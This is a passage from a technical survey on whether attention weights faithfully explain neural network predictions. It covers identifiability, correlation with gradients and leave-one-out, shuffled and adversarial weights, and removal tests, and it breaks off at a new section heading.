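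Transformers score one set of vectors, the keys, and average another, the values, so the proof fails there too. The scores for a whole text still form a matrix whose rank (the number of independent rows) can't exceed the number of entries in a key. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that this limit makes the weights more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues had supposed, though still not reliably unique. They suggest shorter keys or longer value vectors, and their modified models performed about as well as the standard ones on ten text classification datasets.

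Others have tried to correct the weights after they are computed. Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the average and call the remainder effective attention, which can include negative numbers and need not sum to 1. Naim and Asher change the projection used for this subtraction so that the sum is always 1, and call the result efficient attention. Their proof that it is never negative is wrong. For states 1, 2 and 3 with weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, efficient attention is 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

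A more basic difficulty is that effective attention and efficient attention depend only on the states and their weighted average. This makes each map unique, but it discards how the model formed the average, which is arguably what a reader of the map wanted to know. For both sets of weights that give an average of 2, effective attention is (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which rises to the right, and efficient attention is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), which is flat. Neither keeps the peak that the model's own weights may have had in the middle.

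### When the hidden states are alike

If all the hidden states were identical, the weights would have no effect. Mohankumar and colleagues argue that LSTM states are similar enough for this to matter. They measured similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the states. It is 1 if all states point the same way and near 0 if they point in unrelated directions. Over 14 text tasks, the conicity of LSTM states ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

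The underlying argument is sound, because if every state lies within a distance $r$ of some central point, every weighted average does too, and no change in the weights can move the average by more than $2r$. But conicity is a loose measure of this closeness because it ignores the lengths of the states. The one-dimensional states 1, 2 and 3 have a conicity of exactly 1, yet their averages can lie anywhere from 1 to 3. Cosines of 0.43 and 0.77 correspond to angles of about 65 and 40 degrees, so the cones are not very narrow either. Even a small shift in the average can flip a prediction if the output layer is sensitive in that direction. High conicity makes it likely that the weights matter little, but checking this requires changing them.

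Mohankumar and colleagues tried two remedies. Their Orthogonal LSTM removes the component of each new state that points along the mean of the earlier states. Their Diversity LSTM keeps the usual equations but adds conicity to the training loss, which lowered conicity to between 0.04 and 0.24. Shuffling the attention weights then changed the output much more than in an ordinary LSTM. Accuracy stayed similar on most tasks, but on questions about CNN news articles it fell from 63.1% to 58.2% with the Diversity LSTM and to 54.3% with the Orthogonal LSTM. On one artificial question-answering task, the Orthogonal LSTM reached 56.1%, compared with 40.1% for the ordinary LSTM.

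Two hidden states can point in unrelated directions and each still summarize the whole sentence, so these remedies target similarity directly, in the hope that mixing will also decrease. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes a remedy by Tutek and Šnajder that targets mixing itself, with a training objective that ties each hidden state more closely to its own word. As with input-cell attention, the clearer explanation applies to the new network, not the original one.

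### What happens after the average

Attention weights also leave out everything the network does with the average. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a model simple enough to write this out in full, with one attention layer followed by a linear output layer. With a single head its output is

$$f=\sum_t \alpha_t\,(w\cdot v_t),$$

where $v_t$ is the vector that stands for word $t$ in the average and $w$ holds the weights of the output layer. A word with an attention weight of 0.5 contributes nothing if $w\cdot v_t=0$. A word with a weight of 0.1 contributes −0.8 if $w\cdot v_t=-8$. A heat map of the weights would highlight the wrong one.

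Lopardo and colleagues then worked out what two other kinds of explanation give for the same model. The gradient with respect to $e_t$, the input vector for word $t$, is

$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t\left[W_v^{\top}w+\frac{w\cdot(v_t-c)}{\sqrt{m}}\,W_k^{\top}q\right],$$

where the matrices $W_v$ and $W_k$ turn $e_t$ into a value and a key, and $m$ is the number of entries in a key. As in input-cell attention, the attention weight multiplies the whole expression, so some agreement between weights and gradients is built in and is weak evidence that either is right. The bracket contains the output layer, can be positive or negative, and differs from word to word. With several heads the gradient is an average of such expressions, so opposite signs can cancel.

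The other explanation is LIME, which deletes random sets of words, runs the model again each time and fits a linear model to the results. For long texts without repeated words, its coefficient for word $t$ is approximately

$$\tfrac32\left(\alpha_t\,w\cdot v_t-\alpha_t^{0}\,w\cdot v_t^{0}\right),$$

where the superscript 0 marks the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. LIME thus compares what the word contributes with what the placeholder would contribute in the same position, so the result depends on the choice of placeholder.

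Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than the weights alone. That seems right for this model, but the weights can be corrected more simply. By the first equation, multiplying each weight by $w\cdot v_t$ gives every word's exact share of the output. Choi and colleagues did essentially this in RETAIN when they included the output layer in their formula for contributions. The correction works because the model applies nothing nonlinear after the average. Lopardo and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to networks with several layers, and they wouldn't carry over directly to an LSTM placed after the attention either.

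The missing output layer is also why attention weights can't show whether a word counts for or against the predicted class. The weights are never negative, so both kinds of word look the same on the map. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check for this by removing the input with the largest weight. If the model then becomes more confident in its prediction, that input counted against the prediction. Of the nine kinds of explanation they tested, those that can't express a negative effect, including raw attention weights, did worst. Multiplying the weights by their gradients reduced the problem considerably.

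### What the input-cell equation implies

Attention over raw inputs removes the mixing, at least from the average itself. In input-cell attention the weights have a different limitation, which can be derived from the equation that Ismail and colleagues published, although it is not a result they report. For a single hop, the score of time step $j$ is

$$e_j=w_2\cdot\tanh(W_1x_j).$$

The parameters $W_1$ and $w_2$ are fixed after training, so only $x_j$ varies from step to step. The formula contains no hidden state, no position and no neighbouring input.

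Suppose the first four scores are 0, 2, 0 and 1. At step 2, when the model has seen only two inputs, the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. At step 4, they are 0.08, 0.61, 0.08 and 0.22. The second input has $e^2\approx7.4$ times the weight of the first in both cases, and this ratio stays the same however long the series becomes.

The weights therefore can't depend on what the network has computed so far. If a machine's pressure readings matter only after an alarm, the LSTM can learn this rule because its gates depend on the hidden state. The attention scores can't reflect the rule, because a given pressure reading gets the same score before and after the alarm.

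Order has no effect on the final weights either. If we shuffle a series, each input keeps its weight in its new position, and the final average doesn't change. In a series with a single variable, equal values get equal weights, so a value of 0.5 gets the same weight whether the wave is rising or falling. A heat map of the final weights therefore only shows the values of the series after a fixed function has been applied to them.

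The curve must also give an input and its negative opposite scores, because the scoring network has no bias terms and $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$. If a value of 1 scores 2, a value of −1 scores −2 and gets about 1/55 as much weight. A single hop can therefore highlight the peaks of a wave or its troughs, but not both. This could matter for the synthetic data used by Ismail and colleagues, who add 1 to the informative cells in one class and subtract 1 in the other. A hop that highlights the informative block in the first class will tend to give it little weight in the second.

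Averaging over several hops relaxes some of these limits. One hop can give high weight to the peaks and another to the troughs, and the ratio of the weights on two steps is no longer constant. If a second hop scores the same four inputs 0, 0, 0 and 3, the ratio of the averaged weights on steps 2 and 1 rises from 2.2 at step 2 to 5.2 at step 4. But adding hops doesn't make the weights depend on the hidden state or on the order of the inputs, because every hop scores each input separately.

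The constant ratio makes the weights better determined, in one respect, than those of attention over hidden states. With a single hop, the cell receives a running average, which changes by $\alpha_{t,t}(x_t-m_{t-1})$ at step $t$. Anyone who knows the inputs and all the averages can work out $\alpha_{t,t}$ from this change, unless $x_t$ equals the previous average, and then calculate every other weight from it. So although many sets of weights could produce the last average, usually only one could produce the whole sequence of averages that the LSTM receives.

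### What the argument leaves open

The weights can still reflect which values are useful for the task, because training adjusts $W_1$ and $w_2$ to reduce the prediction error. If a fault shows up as a voltage spike, the model can learn to give spikes a high score, and the map will show where they occurred.

A model with equal attention weights can still use order. If the weights are equal throughout, the series 1, 2, 3, 4 gives the LSTM the running averages 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, and the reversed series gives it 4, 3.5, 3, 2.5. The last averages are the same, but the earlier ones differ, so the LSTM can easily tell a rising series from a falling one. It could classify every such series correctly while the final weights stayed equal. The weights would then accurately describe how the last average was computed, but would not show why the model made its decision.

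The argument would not apply to a score that used a short window of inputs instead of one, or that included the position or the hidden state. If one of the features is the change since the previous step, the score can also distinguish a rise from a fall without any change to the equation. Schröder and colleagues suggest that input-cell attention could be refined into a method that scores latent features. Scoring windows would be a natural place to start, at least for frequency.

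### From many weights to one map

Combining the weights from all the steps of a series into one map can create a pattern where there is none. Suppose a model gives every input the same score in a series of 100 steps. At step $t$, each input seen so far has a weight of $1/t$. The first input's weights over all 100 steps add up to $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{100}\approx5.19$, while the last input receives a weight only at the final step, where it is 0.01.

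| Way of combining the weights | Step 1 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sum over all steps | 5.19 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Mean over the steps at which the input was available | 0.052 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| The same mean, with each weight first multiplied by $t$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bias in the sum can hide a real preference. Suppose the last input scores so high that it takes practically all the weight at step 100, while the other scores remain equal. The sum for the last input is then about 1, but the first input still has 5.18 from the earlier steps. The map would highlight the start of the series even though the model's final average consists almost entirely of the last input.

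Taking the mean reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the means for early inputs include weights from early steps, when attention was divided among fewer inputs. Multiplying each weight by $t$ compares it with the uniform value and removes the bias in this case. Using only the last step is simpler and also unbiased, but it leaves out the 99 earlier averages that the LSTM also received. An early peak on a map of summed weights is therefore hard to interpret without the same sum for uniform attention.

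### Scores that use the hidden state

Some recurrent models do let the hidden state influence attention over the inputs. Hernández and Amigó describe one that Qin and colleagues published in 2017 for forecasting from several parallel series, such as the readings of $n$ sensors. At each step the model computes

$$\alpha_t^k=\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{score}(h_{t-1},x^k)\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\big(\mathrm{score}(h_{t-1},x^i)\big)},\qquad u_t=(\alpha_t^1x_t^1,\dots,\alpha_t^nx_t^n),$$

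where $x^k$ is the whole series from sensor $k$, and $u_t$ replaces the current input to the recurrent network. The score depends on the previous hidden state, so a model of this kind could raise the weight on the pressure sensor after an alarm. Because the score also takes in the whole series, it can in principle respond to the shape of a signal.

These weights, however, sum to 1 over the sensors at one moment, not over time, so they can show that pressure had a larger weight than temperature at step 40 but not that step 40 mattered more than step 10. The model also multiplies each reading by its weight without averaging the results, so a weight of 0.1 on a reading of 50 produces a larger value (5) than a weight of 0.9 on a reading of 2 (1.8). And since $x^k$ covers the whole series, the weight at step 40 may partly reflect what the sensor recorded at step 60.

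The model selects time steps with a second attention stage, which averages the hidden states from the first. Each state combines all the sensors and all the earlier steps, so the weights over time have the same mixing problem as in any other recurrent network with attention over its hidden states.

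## Do attention weights agree with other measures of importance?

One way to check a heat map is to compare it with another measure of which inputs mattered. If attention weights show which words drove a prediction, changing or deleting a heavily weighted word should affect the output more than doing the same to a lightly weighted one. Jain and Wallace made this comparison on twelve text datasets. In seven, the model chooses between two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews or chronic and acute anemia in hospital summaries. In four, it answers questions about a passage, and in one, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

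### How Jain and Wallace measured agreement

Their main encoder was a bidirectional LSTM. For every test text they gave each word a gradient score and a leave-one-out score.

They computed the gradients while holding the attention weights fixed, which leaves out any effect a word has by changing those weights. They reasoned that a reader of a heat map wants to know how much a word matters given the attention it received. Leave-one-out includes this effect, because the model recomputes its weights after each deletion, and the results were similar.

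They then compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which looks at every pair of words and checks whether two measures put the pair in the same order:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

For example, the words in the review "truly awful film" might have attention weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, and gradient scores of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1. Both measures rank "awful" above both other words, but they disagree about the order of "truly" and "film". Two of the three pairs agree and one doesn't, so $\tau=(2-1)/3\approx0.33$. If there are no ties, a $\tau$ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% on average for a random ranking.

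The table gives mean values of $\tau$ between attention and each score. Where there are two numbers, they are for the two classes.

| Dataset | Average words | LSTM, gradient | Averaging encoder, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 19 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
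| Anemia (hospital summaries) | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| bAbI 2 (artificial questions) | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

For the LSTM, attention and gradients rank about 70% of word pairs in the same order on SST, but only about 55% on 20 Newsgroups. The correlation was statistically significant for 59% of the SST texts in one class and for all the anemia summaries, although $\tau$ was nearly the same for both groups. Long documents contain enough words to make even a weak correlation significant, so significance is a poor measure of how useful the heat map is.

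### The averaging encoder

The averaging encoder has the same data, attention formula and measure of agreement as the LSTM model, but each of its hidden states represents only one word. Its higher agreement shows that attention can agree with gradients on these tasks, and suggests that the LSTM model's agreement is lower because its hidden states mix information from different words. Jain and Wallace also suspected this.

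The gradient formula shows why. If attention is fixed, the gradient score of word $t$ is proportional to

$$\left|\sum_i \alpha_i\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_t}\right| ,$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights of the output layer and the derivative is taken along the word's own input. In the LSTM, word $t$ affects many hidden states, so its score combines many attention weights. In the averaging encoder it affects only $h_t$, and the sum reduces to $\alpha_t$ times a factor that depends on the word.

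Some of the averaging encoder's agreement is therefore just arithmetic. The same is true of leave-one-out when there is no separate question or second sentence. Deleting word $t$ rescales the other weights and changes the score behind the prediction by

$$\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,\theta\cdot(c-h_t),$$

where $c$ is the original average. So a $\tau$ of 0.69 is more useful as a benchmark for how well the measures agree when every weight belongs to one word than as evidence that the heat maps are right.

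The control isn't perfect, because Jain and Wallace trained the two models separately and the models may have learned to rely on different words. The classification results are the better evidence, because the averaging encoder did about as well as the LSTM on those tasks. It did much worse on question answering, so the contrast on bAbI 2 is between models of very different quality.

### Noise from unimportant words

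Kendall's $\tau$ counts a swap between two irrelevant words as heavily as a swap between the two most important ones. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, four of which matter, and attention ranks those four at the top in the right order but ranks the other 16 at random. Of the 190 pairs of words, the 70 that include an important word all agree, while the other 120 cancel out on average, so the expected $\tau$ is $70/190\approx0.37$. That is close to the SST result, although most readers would be happy with a heat map of these attention weights.

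On longer texts, the same explanation generally requires agreement on more words. IMDB film reviews average 179 words and have a $\tau$ of 0.37, and the measures would have to agree perfectly on about the top 37 words to produce that value. For 20 Newsgroups, however, agreement on the top six words out of 115 would be enough.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged the problem and gave two replies. First, noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, but these agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. The exception was SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. Second, noise should also affect the averaging encoder, but its attention weights agreed with leave-one-out by about 0.375 more than the LSTM's did.

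These replies make it unlikely that noise is the whole explanation, but they don't rule out good agreement on the top few words. Gradients and leave-one-out both estimate effects on the same output, so they can agree even about words with tiny effects. In the averaging encoder, the attention weight multiplies the scores of unimportant words too. Jain and Wallace conceded that agreement might be strong for the top $k$ words, but saw no obvious way to choose $k$ or to correlate two lists that contain different words.

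Noise may affect comparisons between saliency measures as well. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients with the effects of editing tokens in two recent language models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The paper suggests that this is because most tokens have low scores, so noise has more influence. The comparison used only ten responses per model.

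### Are gradients a fair yardstick?

Jain and Wallace argued that poor agreement between attention and several reasonable measures of importance should worry anyone who relies on attention, although they did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth. They admitted that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, tested how well the alternatives agree with each other. They used DistilBERT, a small Transformer, and a bidirectional LSTM like Jain and Wallace's on five datasets. They compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which traces differences from a baseline input back through the network) and two approximations of Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit. The table gives mean $\tau$ over 500 texts per dataset.

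| Comparison | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with the five methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| The methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |

For DistilBERT, the other methods agree with one another even less than attention agrees with them, so a low correlation with any one of them is no reason to single out attention for criticism. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop grading explanations by agreement, because doing so assumes that one method is close to ideal, when several rankings may be equally faithful. Their follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), again rejects rank correlation as a test of attention.

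The LSTM results are less favourable to attention. On SST, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a $\tau$ of 0.87 with each other, but neither exceeded 0.14 with attention. Attention is therefore the outlier in the kind of model Jain and Wallace studied, although the agreement between the other two methods doesn't prove they are right, since similar algorithms can make similar mistakes.

The same LSTMs gained little from learned attention weights. On IMDB, accuracy was 87.4% with equal weights and 87.2% with learned weights. If equal weights work just as well, training would do little to push large weights onto important words, so the poor agreement may not carry over to models that depend on learned attention.

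Results can differ on other tasks. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) compares methods on news summarization and reports that attention and DeepLIFT agreed more closely than any other pair on the XSum dataset, with a Spearman correlation (another measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.64. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) takes disputes over the validity of such tests as a sign that attention is not guaranteed to work as an explanation on a new task.

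### Why use attention at all?

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone would use attention instead of gradients if gradients are good enough to judge attention. They assume that the user is a model developer who wants to know which inputs mattered most for a prediction. Saliency methods, such as gradients, address that question directly and usually follow the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe one step of it. They also cite evidence that saliency methods align words better than attention does even in translation, where attention heat maps began.

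They also distinguish sensitivity, which a plain gradient measures, from saliency, which is how much the input contributed to the output. An input can have a large gradient and still contribute nothing, for example when its value is zero. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a measure of saliency. Jain and Wallace's gradient score does this implicitly, because each word enters their model as a 1 in a long list of zeros.

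Bastings and Filippova argue that saliency methods are better suited than attention weights to showing which inputs matter to a prediction. Their argument is hard to rebut for the text classifiers in this debate. It is weaker for recurrent networks on time series, where Ismail and colleagues' benchmark found no saliency method clearly better than a random ranking for ordinary LSTMs. Bastings and Filippova also point out that deleting a word can create a text unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

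They dismissed attention's speed advantage because a gradient needs only one extra backward pass. That was reasonable for a classifier with one output. But for models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning about an image, *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured about 2.5 to 3 seconds per ten tokens for gradients and 0.02 seconds for attention.

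### Do the weights find informative hidden states?

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights on hidden states with the importance of words. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) instead asked whether the largest weights fall on the hidden states that carry the most information about the output.

They ranked the states in each text by attention weight and grouped states of the same rank across the test set, with all the top-ranked states in one group, all the second-ranked in another, and so on. For each group, they estimated the mutual information between the states and the model's output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They made this estimate by sorting the states into 50 to 200 clusters. They then compared the groups' order by mutual information with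 their order by attention, using a version of $\tau$ that penalizes disagreements near the top more heavily.

They combined three encoders with three ways of scoring attention, on eleven of the twelve datasets. The average $\tau$ was 0.80 for additive attention (the small tanh network described earlier), 0.74 for a deeper scoring network and 0.45 for dot products. A bidirectional LSTM with additive attention reached 0.92, which seems to reverse Jain and Wallace's result for almost the same model.

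The two results are compatible. In "truly awful film", the state at "film" can be highly informative because it also encodes "awful". A large weight on that state would count as a success for Wen and colleagues but as a failure for Jain and Wallace. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't connect the weights to the input words. Pooling also averages out the noise of individual texts, so the heat map for a particular text could be misleading even when a high $\tau$ shows that top-weighted states are informative across a test set.

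The comparison also risks being circular, because a state with a large weight makes up much of the average and so influences the output. To see whether the encoder moves information to wherever the weights are large, Wen and colleagues fixed the attention weights and retrained the rest of the model. The correlation fell on every dataset, by between 0.07 and 1.70. When they instead fixed the hidden states and retrained only the attention, the correlation stayed the same or rose slightly. So the attention layer does learn to find informative states, but it was less reliable when the weights were close to equal, which is a reason not to read much into small differences on a heat map.

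### Inputs that count against the prediction

Jain and Wallace's scores are absolute values, so they don't show whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. An attention map could match their gradient scores perfectly and still highlight words that made the model less confident.

The removal test of Liu and colleagues, which they call the faithfulness violation test, looks for this error. For the input $x^*$ with the largest explanation score, it computes

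$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y},$$

the fall in confidence in the predicted class $\hat y$. A violation occurs if the explanation score and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs, which for attention weights means that confidence rose. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing an input, because any one of them might produce an unnatural example.

The table gives the share of violations for attention alone and for attention combined with its gradient. Yelp contains reviews, AGNews contains news stories, and VQA contains questions about images.

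| Explanation | Yelp | AGNews | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

On Yelp, removing the most heavily weighted input made the model more confident in almost a third of cases. Liu and colleagues mainly attribute this to the weights' lack of a sign, but their figures suggest another cause that is at least as important. Attention alone often picks an input with little effect, and removing such an input can raise or lower confidence. Multiplying the weights by the size of the gradient leaves every score positive, yet it reduced violations as much as adding the sign did, and considerably more on AGNews.

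Gradient-based methods sometimes fail this test too. Integrated Gradients had violations in 4% of cases for one image model and 23% for a convolutional text model. Liu and colleagues also checked four standard measures of faithfulness, including a rank correlation that, like Jain and Wallace's, ignores signs. Explanations with many violations scored about as well on these measures as explanations with few.

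### Comparisons on current models

Today's language models have hundreds of attention heads, so researchers comparing attention with other measures must first choose how to combine the heads. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that averaging attention weights across heads can be quite inaccurate. They learned one coefficient per head from the effects of deleting random parts of the input. The weighted sum predicted the effects of new deletions about as well as methods that run many deletions for every example.

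Kang and colleagues used a similar approach with four models that reason about images. They scored each method by the correlation between its predicted effects of hiding parts of an image and the actual effects. Averaged attention scored about 0.40, gradients about 0.63 and learned combinations of attention heads 0.70 to 0.72. Random importance values scored about 0.30, perhaps because hiding more of the image tends to have a larger effect whichever parts are hidden. Averaged attention was therefore only slightly better than chance, although the heads together contained much of the information needed to predict the effects.

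Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, report closer agreement for averaged attention. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, they averaged the attention each token received over all heads and output positions, and compared this average with the derivatives of all the outputs with respect to that token. Across 85 documents, the mean Spearman correlation was 0.534. It rose to 0.635 when they scaled each attention weight by the length of the vector it multiplies, and dropped to 0.022 when the attention and the derivatives came from different documents.

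When attention weights and derivatives are compared over a whole document rather than for a single decision, much of their agreement may come from the text. The attention profiles of 67 models were very similar on the same document. Derivatives from Mamba and RWKV-4, which have no attention mechanism, matched those profiles about as well as derivatives from a Transformer did. Some tokens seem to matter to almost any language model, so one model's attention might match another model's derivatives quite well. A high correlation over a whole document is therefore weak evidence that the weights explain what is particular to one model's decision.

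In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) distinguish the passages that influenced an answer from those relevant to the question. They trained a linear formula to predict leave-one-out scores from the attention weights of language models that choose among given answers without writing any text first. On 20 of 24 models, the formula's top-ranked passage matched human-annotated evidence more often than the top passage from leave-one-out. It also did better when the model's answer was wrong.

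This is an improvement for finding evidence, but it may be a drawback for explaining a decision, because a wrong answer may have come from a passage that has nothing to do with the right one. Cheng and colleagues also gave models financial questions with a proposed answer to check, and replaced the correct figure with a wrong one or with the letter x. The passages chosen from attention barely changed, while leave-one-out found the marked evidence much less often. The researchers count this stability as robustness, but if the models relied on different passages after the change, a faithful explanation should have changed too.

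## Does changing the weights change the prediction?

Changing the attention weights is a more direct test than correlating them with another score, which is hard to interpret because either could be wrong. If a model classified a review as negative because it attended to "waste", moving that weight to other words should change the prediction. To test this, researchers can keep the trained network and its hidden states fixed, average the hidden states with different weights, and run the output layer again.

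### Shuffled weights

Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights of each test text 100 times and recorded how far the output moved. They measured this with the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)=\tfrac12\sum_k|\hat y_{1k}-\hat y_{2k}| ,$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. With two classes it is simply the change in the probability of either class. They kept the median of the 100 results. For one film review that contains the words "what a waste of time", the model predicted a 0.01 probability of a positive review and gave "waste" a large weight. Shuffling typically moved the prediction by only 0.006.

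Many texts in the other datasets behaved the same way, including some in which a single word had a large weight. The texts with a large weight are more informative, because shuffling nearly equal weights can't change much. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) first found that modifying the weights in dot-product attention never affected the results, because training had always settled on equal weights. They fixed this by starting the training from larger random values.

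The clearest exception was the diabetes task, in which the model predicts whether a hospital summary has the billing code for diabetes. When it predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words reveal the diagnosis. The summaries average 1,858 words, so a large weight would rarely land on one of those words after shuffling. When the model predicted no diabetes, shuffling made little difference. This makes sense because no particular word shows that a patient doesn't have diabetes, so a heat map of such a summary would have no telling word to highlight.

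### Searching for the most different weights

Shuffling tries alternatives at random. Jain and Wallace also searched for the weights that differed most from the model's own while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. For each text they looked for $k$ sets of weights $\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}$ that maximize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha\big)+\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)}\big)$$

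while keeping the TVD from the original output at or below $\epsilon$. Here $\hat\alpha$ stands for the model's own weights. The left-hand sum pushes each new set away from them, and the other sum pushes the new sets away from one another. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers. In practice they used gradient steps with a heavy penalty for exceeding the tolerance.

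JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It compares each set of weights with the average of the two, $\bar\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\alpha')=\tfrac12\sum_i\alpha_i\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{\bar\alpha_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i\alpha'_i\ln\frac{\alpha'_i}{\bar\alpha_i}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical. If no word has weight in both sets, $\bar\alpha_i$ is half of whichever weight is not zero, every logarithm is $\ln 2$, and the divergence is $\ln 2\approx0.69$, the maximum for a text of any length. If the two sets agree exactly on some words and have no overlap on the rest, the divergence is 0.69 times the share of weight on the rest. Moving 58% of the weight to words that had none therefore gives a divergence of about 0.4. In "truly awful film", swapping the weights 0.67 and 0.24 gives only 0.11.

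For many texts, the search came close to the maximum divergence of 0.69. This was only slightly harder when one weight was large. Diabetes was again the exception, with low divergences for summaries that the model labelled diabetic and high ones for the others. In the film review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

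For two-class models, any text of three or more words must mathematically have alternative attention weights that give the same prediction. The new finding was how different they can be. But when the model is confident, a tolerance of 0.01 in probability allows a large change in the score before the final function. A probability of 0.998 corresponds to a score of about 6.2, which can fall to 4.4 before the probability drops by 0.01. At a probability of 0.5, the same tolerance allows the score to move by only 0.04. Some of the predictions counted as unchanged may therefore involve weights that removed more than a quarter of the evidence.

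### Removing the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019), working independently at about the same time, tested the weaker claim that the weights rank the hidden states correctly, whatever words those states represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again. Without rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

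Serrano and Smith tested models that sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted star ratings for film, product and restaurant reviews. The main model attends to the words in each sentence and then to the resulting sentence vectors. They changed only the weights on sentences. Removing the top-weighted sentence almost always affected the prediction more than removing a random one, and when it didn't, the two weights were usually close. However, even when the weights differed by 0.4, the effects were often nearly the same.

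Removing the top-weighted sentence changed the predicted class in only 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. In 84% to 90%, neither removing that sentence nor removing a random one changed the class. In 1% to 3%, only removing the random sentence changed it. Most documents have ten sentences or fewer, so Serrano and Smith were surprised that removing the top one so often made no difference. They thought this was partly because the evidence is spread across sentences. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

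They then removed weights in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. They ranked the weights by attention, at random, by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and by the product of gradient and weight. The attention ranking usually needed fewer removals than the random one, but often needed more than the gradient ranking. In ten of the 16 models they tested with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half the documents. In all 16, the documents for which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those for which the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1.

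The leave-one-out formula for the averaging encoder explains why. It applies to any encoder here because the hidden states stay fixed. The formula multiplies $\alpha_t/(1-\alpha_t)$ by the difference between the class scores of the average and of the removed state. Attention gives only the first factor, while the gradient approximates the second, including its sign. Ranking by the product of attention and gradient uses both factors, and it usually needed slightly fewer removals than ranking by the gradient alone. Ranking by attention also removes states that oppose the decision as well as those that support it, which delays the flip.

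Serrano and Smith also trained models with a single attention layer over all the words, and varied the encoder. With a recurrent encoder, the decision often did not change until a large share of the words had been removed, even though most texts had only a few words with substantial weights. With a convolutional encoder, whose hidden states each cover only a word and its near neighbours, decisions changed much sooner. With no encoder they changed sooner still, and attention ranked the words about as well as the gradient did, or better. Accuracy on Yahoo questions fell only from 75.5% with the recurrent encoder to 72.3% with no encoder.

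Serrano and Smith concluded that the recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over many hidden states. The comparison supports this, because the texts are the same and only the encoder differs. But the comparison probably overstates the benefit to attention. Random rankings mostly improved too when there was no encoder, so these models' predictions were easier to flip by any method.

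### Are substituted weights a fair test?

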